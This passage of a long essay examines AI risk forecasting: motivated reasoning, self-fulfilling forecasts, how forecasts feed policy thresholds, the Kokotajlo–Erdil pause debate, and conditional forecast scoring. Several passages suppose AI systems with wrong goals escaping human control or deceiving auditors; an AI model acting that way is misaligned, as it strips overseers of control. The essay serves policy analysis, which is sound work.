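If the effect carries over to AI, someone who dislikes international regulation would find the risk of extinction less believable in a speech calling for a treaty than in one calling for private investment in safety research. People trying to persuade sceptics might therefore do better to present the forecast separately from any policy proposal.

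### Wishes and motives in the AI debate

Nobody seems to have tested this on AI forecasts by varying how desirable an outcome is or which remedy comes with it. The nearest evidence comes from surveys. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) covers 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public. Each participant rated 15 of 71 statements, such as "AI creates many jobs", on how likely they were to come true within ten years and how good that would be.

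Experts who considered the developments more likely also tended to rate them more positively, with a correlation of 0.39. Among the public, the correlation was 0.04, statistically indistinguishable from zero. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) uses the same German survey but calculates the correlation across developments rather than across people, and also finds almost no relationship (0.05). For example, the public strongly expected criminals to misuse AI, and rated that as the worst of all 71 developments.

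The correlation between how much experts expect from AI and how much they like it could be wishful thinking, or experts who have seen AI work well might both expect more from it and like it more. A survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* describes an older test for wishful thinking in AI forecasts. The "law" is that people predict exciting technologies will arrive just in time for them to benefit, so older people should predict shorter waits. In a collection of predictions about human-level AI, the correlation between age and predicted waiting time was −0.017, which is close to zero. This is only weak evidence against wishful thinking, because the supposed motive is to escape death, and human-level AI wouldn't obviously save anyone's life.

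People also have reasons to *promote* forecasts, whether or not they believe them. A company that sells AI benefits if customers think that everyone will soon need it. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that the industry benefits from frightening forecasts too. He contrasts AI companies, which talk at length about future risks, with the cigarette companies of the 1950s, which answered evidence of harm by asking for more research.

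Campaigners also choose what to emphasize. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that warnings about extinction won't build the public movement that regulation needs. *AI risk communication for public mobilization* summarizes a message test with 1,063 people. In every demographic group, risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people, and existential risk had the least. A campaigner who followed this advice would talk about jobs even if extinction worried them more. The result makes it less plausible that campaigners warn of extinction merely because it wins support.

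These motives are a reason to look harder at the evidence for a forecast, but they don't show that it is false. Since both sides have them, they don't favour either side.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast is self-fulfilling if publishing it makes the event more likely, and self-defeating if publishing it makes the event less likely. The sociologist Robert Merton wrote the classic essay on self-fulfilling prophecies in 1948. A rumour that a sound bank will fail, for example, can make it fail if enough depositors believe the rumour and withdraw their money.

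In *Performative Prediction*, a paper on machine learning, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction "performative" if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. If a bank's model estimates that a borrower is likely to default, the bank may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. If a model predicts where crimes will happen, the police may go there and deter them.

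*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports experiments with 1,305 people that looked for self-fulfilling predictions. Participants could take Box B alone or take both boxes. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an "AI system" had predicted that they would take it alone, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. The contents were already fixed, so taking both always paid $1 more. Even so, 41% of participants in the first experiment took Box B alone, compared with 26% when a random wheel determined its contents.

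In the last experiment, participants played five rounds. The "AI" did no real forecasting and repeated the same prediction about each person every round, yet its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. But accuracy rose mainly among the people the AI always predicted would take both boxes. Box B was always empty for them, so they may have just learned that taking it alone paid nothing.

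If a forecast affects the outcome, an accurate forecaster has to allow for that effect. Let p be the published probability of an event, and q the true probability once people have reacted to it. The forecast is self-consistent if q = p. Perdomo and colleagues call the equivalent property of a model "performative stability", which means that the model is the best predictor of the data that its own use produces.

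Suppose the event is an AI catastrophe, and that people take more precautions the more likely they think it is:

q = 0.5 − 0.4p

Suppose that publishing a forecast of p makes the true probability 0.5 − 0.4p. If the forecaster publishes 50%, the true probability falls to 30%. If the forecaster then publishes 30%, people relax and it rises to 38%. Further revisions give 34.8% and 36.1%, and they converge on 0.5/1.4, or about 36%, which is the only forecast that would still be correct after people read it.

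Now suppose the event is a race between two governments to build superintelligence, and each prepares to race if it expects the other to:

q = 0.1 + 0.8p

Publishing a forecast of 20% makes the actual probability 26%, publishing 26% makes it 30.8%, and so on, with the forecasts approaching 50% (0.1/0.2 = 0.5). Much of the danger then comes from the forecasts themselves, though someone watching the numbers rise might think the forecasters were gradually discovering how dangerous the situation already was.

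Revising a forecast repeatedly doesn't always lead to a stable one. If publishing a forecast p makes the event's probability q = 1 − p, a forecaster who starts at 80% would revise to 20%, then back to 80%, and so on forever, even though publishing 50% would produce 50%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a model leads to a stable one under certain conditions, including that outcomes aren't too sensitive to changes in the model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of later work, describes methods that prevent large jumps between revisions. In the example above, a forecaster who moved only halfway from 80% to 20% would reach 50% in one step.

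A self-consistent forecast isn't always the most accurate one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that methods for finding stable predictions can end up at the one with the largest expected error. This happens in the race example. The error here is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the race happens and 0 if it doesn't. The self-consistent forecast of 50% has an expected error of 0.25, the worst possible in this example. Publishing 0% makes the true probability 10%, and publishing 100% makes it 90%, so either forecast has an expected error of only 0.10.

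The forecast also affects how much harm occurs. In the catastrophe example, publishing 100% would reduce the true probability to 10%, compared with 36% for the self-consistent forecast. Someone who cared only about preventing the catastrophe would have a reason to exaggerate. In the race example, the same person would have a reason to publish 0%. Both formulas assume that people believe the forecaster, but people may stop believing someone who exaggerates or reassures for effect. Whether forecasters should ever sacrifice accuracy for influence is a normative question. I think they usually shouldn't, because they would lose trust.

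### Why a successful warning looks like a mistake

Imagine 100 separate dangers that all follow the catastrophe formula. If nobody worried about them, about 50 would happen. A forecaster publishes a 50% probability for each, people take precautions, and about 30 happen. The forecaster now looks overconfident by 20 percentage points, although the warnings prevented about 20 disasters. For a single danger, it's even harder to see that the warning worked, because there is a 70% chance that it doesn't happen.

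The forecaster was right about the conditional claim (a 50% chance if people ignore the danger) but wrong about the predictive one. However, the results would look the same if each danger had carried a 30% risk from the start and nobody had reacted, so any forecaster whose prediction fails can claim that the warning worked. To check this, we'd have to find out whether people took precautions and whether those precautions could have lowered the risk enough. Forecasters can make this easier by publishing both numbers in advance: 50% if nobody acts, and 36% given how people will probably respond.

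An AI forecast could make what it predicts more likely in some ways and less likely in others. A prediction that superintelligence will arrive by 2030 might persuade investors to fund it and governments to restrict it. Calling superintelligence inevitable might discourage the cooperation that could stop it. It's hard to know which effect is larger.

### Véliz's argument against prediction

The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz thinks we should trust predictions about people much less. In *Prophecy* (Véliz and Green, 2026), a conversation about her book of the same name, she says that predictions in public life are, more often than not, "power plays in disguise". When a technology executive says that everyone will soon use AI for everything, she argues, the executive wants people to believe it and buy the product, and isn't trying to work out whether it is true. She advises listeners to treat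 such predictions as "invitations for defiance".

The New World's *When tech bros predict the future, boo loudly* applies her argument to Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who told graduating students that AI would become part of their work whatever path they chose. The students booed. Telling people that they will all have to use AI may lead them to use it, whereas forecasting rain doesn't affect the weather.

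Véliz's best example is hiring. Suppose an algorithm rates someone as unemployable, and most companies use similar algorithms trained on similar data. The person doesn't get a job, and the company can cite this as proof that the algorithm was accurate. She concludes that we shouldn't make predictions about individuals when deciding on jobs, grants or criminal justice. She accepts forecasts about populations, such as in public health and supply chains, but wants companies to focus on preparation rather than prediction.

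Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, had already replied to this kind of view in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He said people who make decisions about complex topics already rely on forecasts, usually without stating them. Holding a congressional hearing on AI risk, for instance, implies that the risk is large enough to matter, but the participants rarely say how large they think it is. Publishing probabilities gives others something definite to disagree with. Karger doesn't think forecasts are enough by themselves, and he concedes that there is less evidence so far that subjective forecasts about geopolitics are useful than there is for, say, weather forecasts.

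I find Karger's reply convincing for most AI policy. Preparation doesn't remove the need for forecasts, because a government that can't prepare for every danger must choose which ones to spend money on. Véliz's hiring example also doesn't count against estimates of catastrophic risk, which aren't judgments about individuals. Her suspicion of executives is reasonable, but listeners can act on it by asking for evidence.

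Véliz relies on a forecast herself. She calls fears of existential risk extremely speculative partly because she thinks we are "very far away" from AI much smarter than people. If she gave a date or a probability, people who expect such AI soon could see how much of their disagreement with her is about timing and how much is about her objection to accepting surveillance to prevent a catastrophe.

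## From a forecast to a recommendation

Whether someone has good reason to support a policy depends on how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, but also on how much the policy would help, what its drawbacks are, and what they value. Two people with very different estimates of the risk can therefore have good reason to support the same policy, and two people who agree on the risk can want opposite policies.

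### When a difference in forecasts matters

Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of L, and its probability is p if nobody takes new precautions. A measure would cost c and remove a fraction r of the risk. Without the measure, the expected loss is pL. With it, people pay c and still face an expected loss of (1 − r)pL. The measure is therefore worth taking if c is less than rpL, or in other words if

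p > c/(rL)

The right-hand side is the threshold, the probability above which the measure is worth its cost.

In a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median forecast of existential catastrophe from AI was 0.12% in a sceptical group and 20% in a worried group. In an invented example, the measure does 1 unit of harm and the catastrophe would do 10,000. If the measure removes 10% of the risk, the threshold for supporting it is a forecast of 1/(0.1 × 10,000) = 0.1%, and both forecasters should support it. If it removes only 1% of the risk, the threshold is 1%, and only the worried forecaster should support it.

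| Forecast | Share of risk removed | Expected loss avoided | Cost | Worth taking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 10% | 1.2 | 1 | Yes, barely |
| 20% | 10% | 200 | 1 | Yes |
| 0.12% | 1% | 0.12 | 1 | No |
| 20% | 1% | 20 | 1 | Yes |

One forecast is about 167 times the other, but this difference changes the recommendation only for measures with a threshold between 0.12% and 20%. Both forecasters should also reject any measure with a threshold above 20%, such as one that costs 500 and removes 10% of the risk, which has a threshold of 50%.

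Even when the sceptic and the worried forecaster both support a measure, they won't value it equally. In the first two rows, it is worth 1.2 units to the sceptic and 200 to the worried forecaster. A legislator with the sceptic's forecast might vote for the measure but make no effort to get it passed.

The fraction r is a causal forecast (a forecast of the difference an action would make), and people can disagree about it too. Suppose the sceptic thinks the measure would remove 10% of the risk, while the worried forecaster thinks it would remove only 0.04%, because a dangerous AI would easily get around it. The worried forecaster's threshold is then 25%, so the sceptic should support the measure and the worried forecaster should oppose it. Someone may therefore oppose a safety rule even though they think AI is extremely dangerous.

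Many measures also have benefits that don't depend on a catastrophe. An audit that looks for signs of deception in an AI system may find ordinary security flaws as well. If these side benefits are worth b, the threshold falls to (c − b)/(rL). If b exceeds c, the measure is worth taking even for someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is zero.

### Equal forecasts, opposite policies

Values enter the rule mainly through L and c. Two people might agree that AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone, that a ten-year pause would remove 40% of that risk, and that the pause would delay medical advances that could have saved 20 million lives a year, or 200 million in total. If one of them counts only the 8 billion people alive today, their threshold is 200 million/(0.4 × 8 billion) = 6.25%, so a 5% risk doesn't justify the pause. If the other also counts 100 billion people who could live in the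 future, the threshold falls to about 0.46%, and the pause looks like an obvious choice.

The two people disagree about whether someone who never exists has lost anything, or whether the world is worse without them. Philosophers disagree about this too.

Concern for future people can also be a reason against a pause, because a pause that never ended could leave them much worse off. In the example, the pause cuts the chance of extinction by 2 percentage points. If a future without advanced AI would be half as good as one with it, then any chance above 4% that the pause becomes permanent would make it bad for future people on balance. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the chance of not restarting for an extremely long time is low. She compares people who worry about it to someone on fire who doesn't want anyone to put out the flames, in case they can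 never get warm again. Someone could share all her values and still disagree with her because they expect a pause to be harder to lift.

People also differ in their attitude to risk. The threshold rule treats a 1% chance of losing 10,000 as being as bad as a certain loss of 100, but people who buy fire insurance usually pay more than their expected loss. Suppose someone gives catastrophic losses ten times their ordinary weight. The threshold for the measure that removes 1% of the risk then falls from 1% to 0.1%, so the measure is worth taking even on a forecast of 0.12%. Someone who hates wasting money may instead reject this measure, because even on the 20% forecast it has only a 0.2% chance of preventing a catastrophe, and prefer to spend the money on something that will almost certainly help.

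The rule also adds up costs and benefits regardless of who gets them. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes two loose camps, Alignment and Ethics. It treats the usual picture of them as a caricature, but does find a difference in values that doesn't depend on how likely each camp considers a catastrophe. Alignment's research mostly aims to protect as many people as possible, including future generations, while Ethics gives priority to people who are already badly off, such as those harmed by biased software.

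Suppose the measure that removes 10% of the risk takes its funding from programmes for poor people, and someone counts that loss three times as heavily. That person's threshold for supporting the measure rises from 0.1% to 0.3%. Two people who both put the risk at 0.12% would disagree about the measure if only one of them gave the poor this extra weight.

Some harms are hard to measure in the same units as lives. At a panel in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called for a pause in training the most advanced AI systems. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, objected that a ban on training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin 2026, *DealBook AI panel*). That is partly a forecast, and it conflicts with Plan A, which relies mainly on inspections of large data centres. But two people who expected the same amount of surveillance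 could still disagree about how much safety would justify it. If one of them thinks privacy is a right that governments shouldn't trade away at all, no value of c captures that objection.

### The debate between Kokotajlo and Erdil

A recent debate shows how a difference in forecasts can matter for one decision and hardly at all for another. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought together Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Patel (2026) published their conversation on November 27 as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* and wrote that the two had agreed on much more than he expected.

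Their main disagreement was about how likely an intelligence explosion is before 2029, meaning a rapid acceleration that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Patel said Erdil put the probability at around 20% and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil himself gave a 10–20% chance of a "software-only singularity" over the next three years. In this scenario, AI systems keep finding more efficient ways to use a fixed pool of computing power and a roughly fixed amount of data. Each improvement speeds up the next, until perhaps ten years of progress happen in six months. Erdil doesn't think the evidence is strong enough to give this a high probability.

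Kokotajlo considers it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027, though he thinks it could take until 2028 or 2029. He expects progress to accelerate after that, probably by a lot, and thinks current weaknesses, such as AI's need for a lot of data to learn something, would then disappear fairly quickly.

Patel introduced Kokotajlo as believing that AI is likely to kill us all within the next few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying that people will probably lose control to AI systems with the wrong goals "unless we substantially slow down the AI companies". Patel had turned a conditional claim into a prediction and replaced loss of control with death.

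By Patel's account, the two agreed that 20% and 50% are not hugely different and that either is high enough to require a serious plan, which they think nobody has. The threshold rule supports making a plan at either figure. The burden of preparing one is small compared with the harm an intelligence explosion could do, so the probability needed to justify it is surely far below 20%. They also agreed that the US should stop antagonizing China if a global treaty will be needed to make superintelligence go well.

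Patel named another crux (a question whose answer would change someone's view on the larger dispute): how well future AI systems will treat people once they greatly outnumber and outthink us, and how much it should reassure us that current systems mostly seem nice. This could matter more than the dispute about timing. Suppose, using invented figures, that Erdil thought an intelligence explosion would have a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe and Kokotajlo thought 70%. Multiplying these by their probabilities of an explosion gives overall risks of 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% and 0.5 × 0.7 = 35%. The disagreement about timing multiplies the gap by 2.5, and the disagreement about catastrophe multiplies it by seven.

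They also disagreed about whether to pause. One section of the transcript is titled "Why Ege thinks it's too early to pause", and the line Patel chose as the episode's subtitle suggests a reason: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." Even someone who thinks the danger is very high can make this argument. If the public will tolerate only one pause, it makes sense to save it until people understand the problem and will use the time well.

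The argument depends on how soon the danger will arrive. If a pause today would remove 20% of the risk, a pause a year from now would remove 40%, and a pause would be useless once AI has automated AI research, then waiting a year is better only if the chance of automation within that year is below 50%. Kokotajlo's forecast for 2027 is slightly above 50%, so on his view it would be better to pause now. Erdil's median date for full automation of all work is 2040. Automating AI research alone could happen earlier, but he presumably thinks it is much less likely to happen within a year. With these numbers, two people who had the same values and agreed about the benefits of waiting would still choose different dates because their forecasts differ.

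Some of this should become clearer soon. Patel reports that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil expects AI that year that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

### Agreement without shared reasons

People may not need to agree about the future before they act. In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas apply the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" to AI policy. In such an agreement, people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Stix and Maas think this suits situations where action is urgent and the parties are not close to settling their underlying dispute.

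The best example in AI came four years later, when Kokotajlo and two other members of the *AI 2027* team, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, joined Narayanan and Kapoor to write down what they agreed on. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini brought them together and wrote the first draft of *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan et al., 2025), which appeared on the blog of the magazine Asterisk. The paper grew out of a two-day workshop where participants looked for strong disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none.

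The two sides also disagree about much else. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues against six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses. Four are about what will or could happen: advanced AI will spread slowly, progress has strict speed limits, superintelligence is somewhere between meaningless and impossible, and people can control AI well enough without aligning it. The other two are recommendations to give "speculative" risks a lower priority and not to prepare for risks that aren't immediate enough. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide to AI as Normal Technology has a section on why it is hard to find a middle ground with *AI 2027*.

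Still, they agreed on quite specific policies. Developers of the most advanced systems should have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should check those systems during and at the end of training. AI systems should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres and government decision-making. Governments should strengthen protections for whistleblowers, hire people with the expertise to follow the industry, and watch for a secret intelligence explosion.

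The two sides often support the same measures for different reasons. Both want research on alignment and additional controls that would work even if alignment fails. Narayanan and Kapoor expect those controls to help manage AI as it comes into use. The *AI 2027* team agrees for weaker systems but expects the controls to fail as AI becomes superhuman, which makes alignment far more important to them. The *AI 2027* team also fears that a secret intelligence explosion may really happen. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a shortage of real-world data and other bottlenecks to prevent one, but they still think secrecy would get in the way of oversight.

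We would expect this from the threshold rule, because disclosure, audits and government expertise are fairly cheap and help with fraud, security flaws and biased systems as well as catastrophes.

The agreement on policy also seems to have outlasted some of the agreement on forecasts. In 2025 all five thought "strong AGI", meaning AI that at least matches top humans at virtually everything people can do, would probably not arrive before 2029. Kokotajlo's median was 2030. A year later he thought it more likely than not that AI would beat every human expert before 2029. But his group still supports mandatory testing and outside evaluators, and his new forecast gives him no reason to drop that support.

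Stix and Maas warn that such agreements can break down suddenly when a new question comes up. An obvious candidate, from a footnote to the common-ground statement, is whether to hand important decisions to AI. The *AI 2027* team thinks this may make sense in future if people have rigorously shown that the systems are aligned or adequately controlled. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to remain a job for humans. Both can oppose handing over control today, but they could disagree if alignment were convincingly demonstrated.

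Stix and Maas also see this kind of agreement as a stopgap. It can't be used to convince people that AI policy is urgent, because they must already think so before they will set aside their deeper disagreements. If the wording is sloppy, the parties may not have agreed on any particular policy.

### Cheap measures and costly ones

One objection is that this kind of agreement is only possible for measures with minor downsides. Nearly everyone can support audits. But a pause could cost companies billions and delay new medicines for years, so people will want to know exactly how likely the catastrophe is before they accept one.

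There is a fair amount of evidence for this. The common-ground statement doesn't mention a pause. In March 2023, more than 30,000 people signed an open letter that asked AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. According to Bristow and colleagues, researchers who work on AI's present harms criticized the letter for putting too much weight on speculative risks, even though the two camps support many of the same policies. (The letter can't show whether values or forecasts caused the split, because the camps also disagree about how likely AI is to escape human control.)

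Dario Amodei and the AI Futures Project offer the clearest comparison. On November 30, 2026, Amodei published proposals for slowing the most advanced AI development. Lifland (2026) replied for the group the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supporting Amodei's proposals for compulsory risk assessments, independent testing, and outside evaluators with roughly an employee's access. But Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", while the group wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown.

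Amodei and Lifland both take the danger seriously. Amodei believes that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that people can build it safely. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants a deal. They disagree about how hard alignment is and what a pause would achieve, and possibly about how much the benefits of AI are worth.

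A vague proposal can hide a dispute like this one. *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) recounts that Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down on September 12, 2026, and that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier. People can say yes to "slowing down", the kind of sloppy wording Stix and Maas warn about, whether they have in mind a few weeks of extra testing or a decade without superintelligence. The agreement may therefore not be a counterexample to the objection, even though slowing down sounds costly.

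The objection is also slightly wrong about why burdensome measures divide people, because what matters is the burden relative to how much risk the measure removes. Amodei committed Anthropic to try a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new model for AI research. The AI Futures Project's modelling suggests that keeping this up throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, while delaying one large training run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These are uncertain medians, and Lifland thinks the second is a slight underestimate. If a day's delay is worth the same in both cases, the six-week postponement is as worthwhile as the waiting period only if its burden is several times smaller, so a modest-looking measure can have a higher threshold than a drastic one.

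People can also redesign a burdensome measure so that more of them will accept it. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, thinks there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. According to Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he wants labs to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft, which gives the pause a definite end. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a pause by a single company that would resume training if no one else joined. During the pause, its researchers would move to alignment and product work, so the company would lose less.

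The two forecasters could also agree now to pause only if a particular warning sign appears. Suppose a pause would do 100 units of harm and halve the risk of a catastrophe that would do 10,000. A pause is then worthwhile if the risk is above 2%, so the forecaster who puts it at 20% wants one now and the sceptic, who puts it at 0.12%, doesn't. Suppose both also think the sign has a 50% chance of appearing if a catastrophe is on the way and a 0.5% chance otherwise. If it appeared, the sceptic's estimate would rise to 0.0006/(0.0006 + 0.005) ≈ 11%, well above the 2% threshold. The sceptic can therefore sign the agreement today, while expecting only about a 0.6% chance that the pause will happen.

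The worried forecaster should sign too, but won't be satisfied, because half of all catastrophes would arrive without the warning sign. Each would also have to trust the other to recognize the sign. Irving points out a similar weakness in asking companies to promise to pause if others do. Companies would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals are doing, which they tend not to do.

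## Conditional questions and how they are scored

An overall probability of catastrophe mixes the risk with a pause in AI development and the risk without one. Conditional questions, which have the form "if A happens, how likely is B?", separate the two. Forecasters receive a score only if A happens. They usually answer such questions in pairs, one for if A happens and one for if it doesn't.

*Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023), from the forecasting website Metaculus, gives an example in which users estimated the chance that the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would fall below $1 trillion by 2025. They put it at 56% if Microsoft's search engine Bing reached 5% of the search market, and at 44% if it didn't. Two people could agree on how likely each event is but disagree about how much one depends on the other, and a conditional pair like this can make that disagreement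 visible.

### From a question to a score

The first step is to word the condition and the outcome so that a stranger could check both. "If AI development slows down" is too vague. A usable condition might be that the American and Chinese governments both announce, before January 1, 2028, a ban of at least six months on training runs above a stated size. The outcome might be that an accident or attack involving an AI system kills at least 10,000 people between that date and the start of 2031. The condition has to come before the outcome, because otherwise a disaster in 2027 could provoke the ban and then be counted as having happened under it. A question about human extinction won't work, because nobody would be left to score it if extinction happened.

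Each forecaster then gives two probabilities, P(B|A) and P(B|not A). Suppose Ana says 5% with a ban and 14% without one, while Ben says 10% either way because he thinks a ban would make no difference. The organizer can already check whether these numbers fit the forecasters' other beliefs. If Ana thinks a ban has a 30% chance of happening, her overall forecast for B must be 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 14% = 11.3%. If she has told a newspaper that B has a 30% chance, at least one of her numbers needs to change.

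Once it is clear whether the ban happened, the organizer cancels the question about the branch that didn't occur. The organizer scores the other question when its outcome is known. A common method is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% earns 0.25.

| What happens | Ana's score | Ben's score |
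|---|---|---|
| Ban, no disaster | 0.05² = 0.0025 | 0.10² = 0.01 |
| Ban, disaster | 0.95² = 0.9025 | 0.90² = 0.81 |
| No ban, no disaster | 0.14² = 0.0196 | 0.10² = 0.01 |
| No ban, disaster | 0.86² = 0.7396 | 0.90² = 0.81 |

Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, call a scoring rule proper if forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they really believe. The Brier score has this property. If someone believes the probability is p and reports f, their expected score is

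p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on f, so the forecaster minimizes the expected score by setting f equal to p. Someone who believes the probability is 20% and reports 20% expects a score of 0.16. Reporting 5% to sound reassuring raises the expected score to 0.1825.

A single score is weak evidence of who is right. If there is no ban, Ben has an 86% chance of scoring better than Ana even if all her numbers are correct, because there will probably be no disaster. To compare forecasters, the organizer needs many questions. Suppose Ana and Ben answered a long series of unrelated questions like the one about the ban, with Ana saying 5% and Ben saying 10% each time, and 5% was always the correct probability. Ana's average lead would be only 0.0025 per question. It would take about 300 scored questions for that lead to reach twice its standard error, a usual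 test for whether a result is more than luck. If each condition had a 10% chance of happening, the organizer would have to ask about 3,000 questions to have 300 scored.

### Markets that refund bets

People can also bet on conditional questions. A trader might pay 12 cents for a contract on a disaster, conditional on a ban. If there is no ban, the trader gets the 12 cents back. If there is a ban, the contract pays $1 for a disaster and nothing otherwise. A price of 12 cents suggests that traders put the probability of a disaster, given a ban, at about 12%.

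The economist Robin Hanson proposed using such markets to make decisions, an idea called futarchy. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight (2025) gives the example of a Tesla board deciding whether to fire Elon Musk. The board could open two markets on what Tesla's share price will be in six months, one that refunds all bets unless Musk leaves and one that refunds them unless he stays. If the price is higher in the first market, perhaps the board should fire him.

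Refunds make it unprofitable to think hard about unlikely conditions. Suppose a trader believes that the contract selling for 12 cents is really worth 20. Without a condition, they would expect to make 8 cents on 12, a return of 67%. If the condition has only a 5% chance of happening, the expected profit falls to 0.4 cents, or about 3%, and the trader may have to lock up the money for years to get it. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, lists the nuisance of refunds as one reason prediction markets have been slow to try conditional questions. (Another is that sports betting attracts more customers.)

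The same problem affects forecasters who don't bet. Someone who expects no ban can claim that a ban would make disaster 90% likely, and will almost certainly never get a score for it. This matters for AI because the most consequential proposals are often unlikely to be adopted. Even Plan A says its slowdown probably won't happen, and if it doesn't, nobody will learn how accurate the forecasts of its effects were.

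### What a pause reveals and what it changes

Even perfectly accurate conditional forecasts can mislead people who are deciding what to do. They want to know what an action would change, but the forecast also reflects anything else the condition would reveal about the world.

In an invented example, rivalry between AI developers is equally likely to be intense or mild. A pause happens 10% of the time under intense rivalry and 50% of the time under mild rivalry.

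| Rivalry | Pause? | Probability of this combination | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intense | Yes | 5% | 15% |
| Intense | No | 45% | 20% |
| Mild | Yes | 25% | 3% |
| Mild | No | 25% | 4% |

A pause happens 30% of the time in total. The correct conditional forecasts are

P(catastrophe | pause) = (0.05 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.03)/0.30 = 5%

P(catastrophe | no pause) = (0.45 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.04)/0.70 ≈ 14.3%

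The gap is 9.3 percentage points, but the pause itself accounts for only 3 of them. If a government imposed a pause regardless of the state of the rivalry, the risk would be 0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 3% = 9%. If it ruled one out, the risk would be 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 4% = 12%. The rest of the gap arises because pauses mostly happen when rivalry is mild, and the risk is much lower then with or without a pause. Learning that a pause has happened raises the probability of mild rivalry from 50% to 83%.

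Statisticians write P(B|A) for the probability of B after observing A, and P(B|do(A)) for the probability of B if someone makes A happen. A causal forecast compares P(B|do(A)) with P(B|do(not A)). Using conditional forecasts in place of causal ones can easily change a recommendation. In the conditional forecasts, a pause appears to remove 65% of the risk, but it actually removes 25%. Someone who thinks a pause is as bad as a 5-point increase in the risk of catastrophe would support it based on the first figure and oppose it based on the second.

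The error can also go the other way. Karger, Monrad and colleagues point out in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) that a forecaster could be sure that mask mandates save lives and still predict more COVID-19 deaths with a mandate than without one, because governments are most likely to impose mandates when many people are dying. The same could easily happen with AI. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI systems turn out to be very dangerous, and that governments would pause development 60% of the time if they do and 5% of the time if they don't. Suppose also that a pause always cuts the risk by a quarter, from 40% to 30% in the dangerous case and from 2% to 1.5% in the other. The conditional forecasts would then be about 23% with a pause and 6% without, and a careless reader would conclude that pausing roughly quadruples the risk.

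An action can also reveal something about the person who takes it. In one of Dynomight's examples, traders think a new chief executive would be slightly better for Tesla than Musk, but they have heard a rumour that the chair of the board hates him and might wreck the company to destroy his wealth. If the chair fires him, the rumour is probably true, so traders should expect a lower share price if he goes, even though firing him would help.

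Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate of roughly a 15% chance of catastrophe if the world adopts Plan A has the same ambiguity. In a world that adopts Plan A, rival governments take the danger seriously and let each other's inspectors into their data centres. They would probably take other precautions as well. Some of the gap between 15% and his much higher estimates may therefore come from the kind of world that would adopt the plan rather than from the plan's effects.

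Conditional forecasts are still useful. An insurer who hears that a pause has begun, and who had no influence over it, should use the 5%. These forecasts also work well for finding out what people disagree about, as long as both sides know whether they mean observing a pause or causing one.

### Asking about more variables

Hidden differences in rivalry cause the error in the first example, so forecasters could also answer questions about rivalry. They would give four conditional probabilities instead of two: 15% and 20% for intense rivalry, and 3% and 4% for mild rivalry. Weighting each pair by the overall chance of that level of rivalry and adding the results gives the correct causal forecasts, 9% and 12%.

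The four numbers also show a difference that is lost in the average. A pause lowers the risk by 5 points under intense rivalry but by only 1 point under mild rivalry, where pauses are more common. A government that knew which situation it was in would do better to use the figure for that situation than the average.

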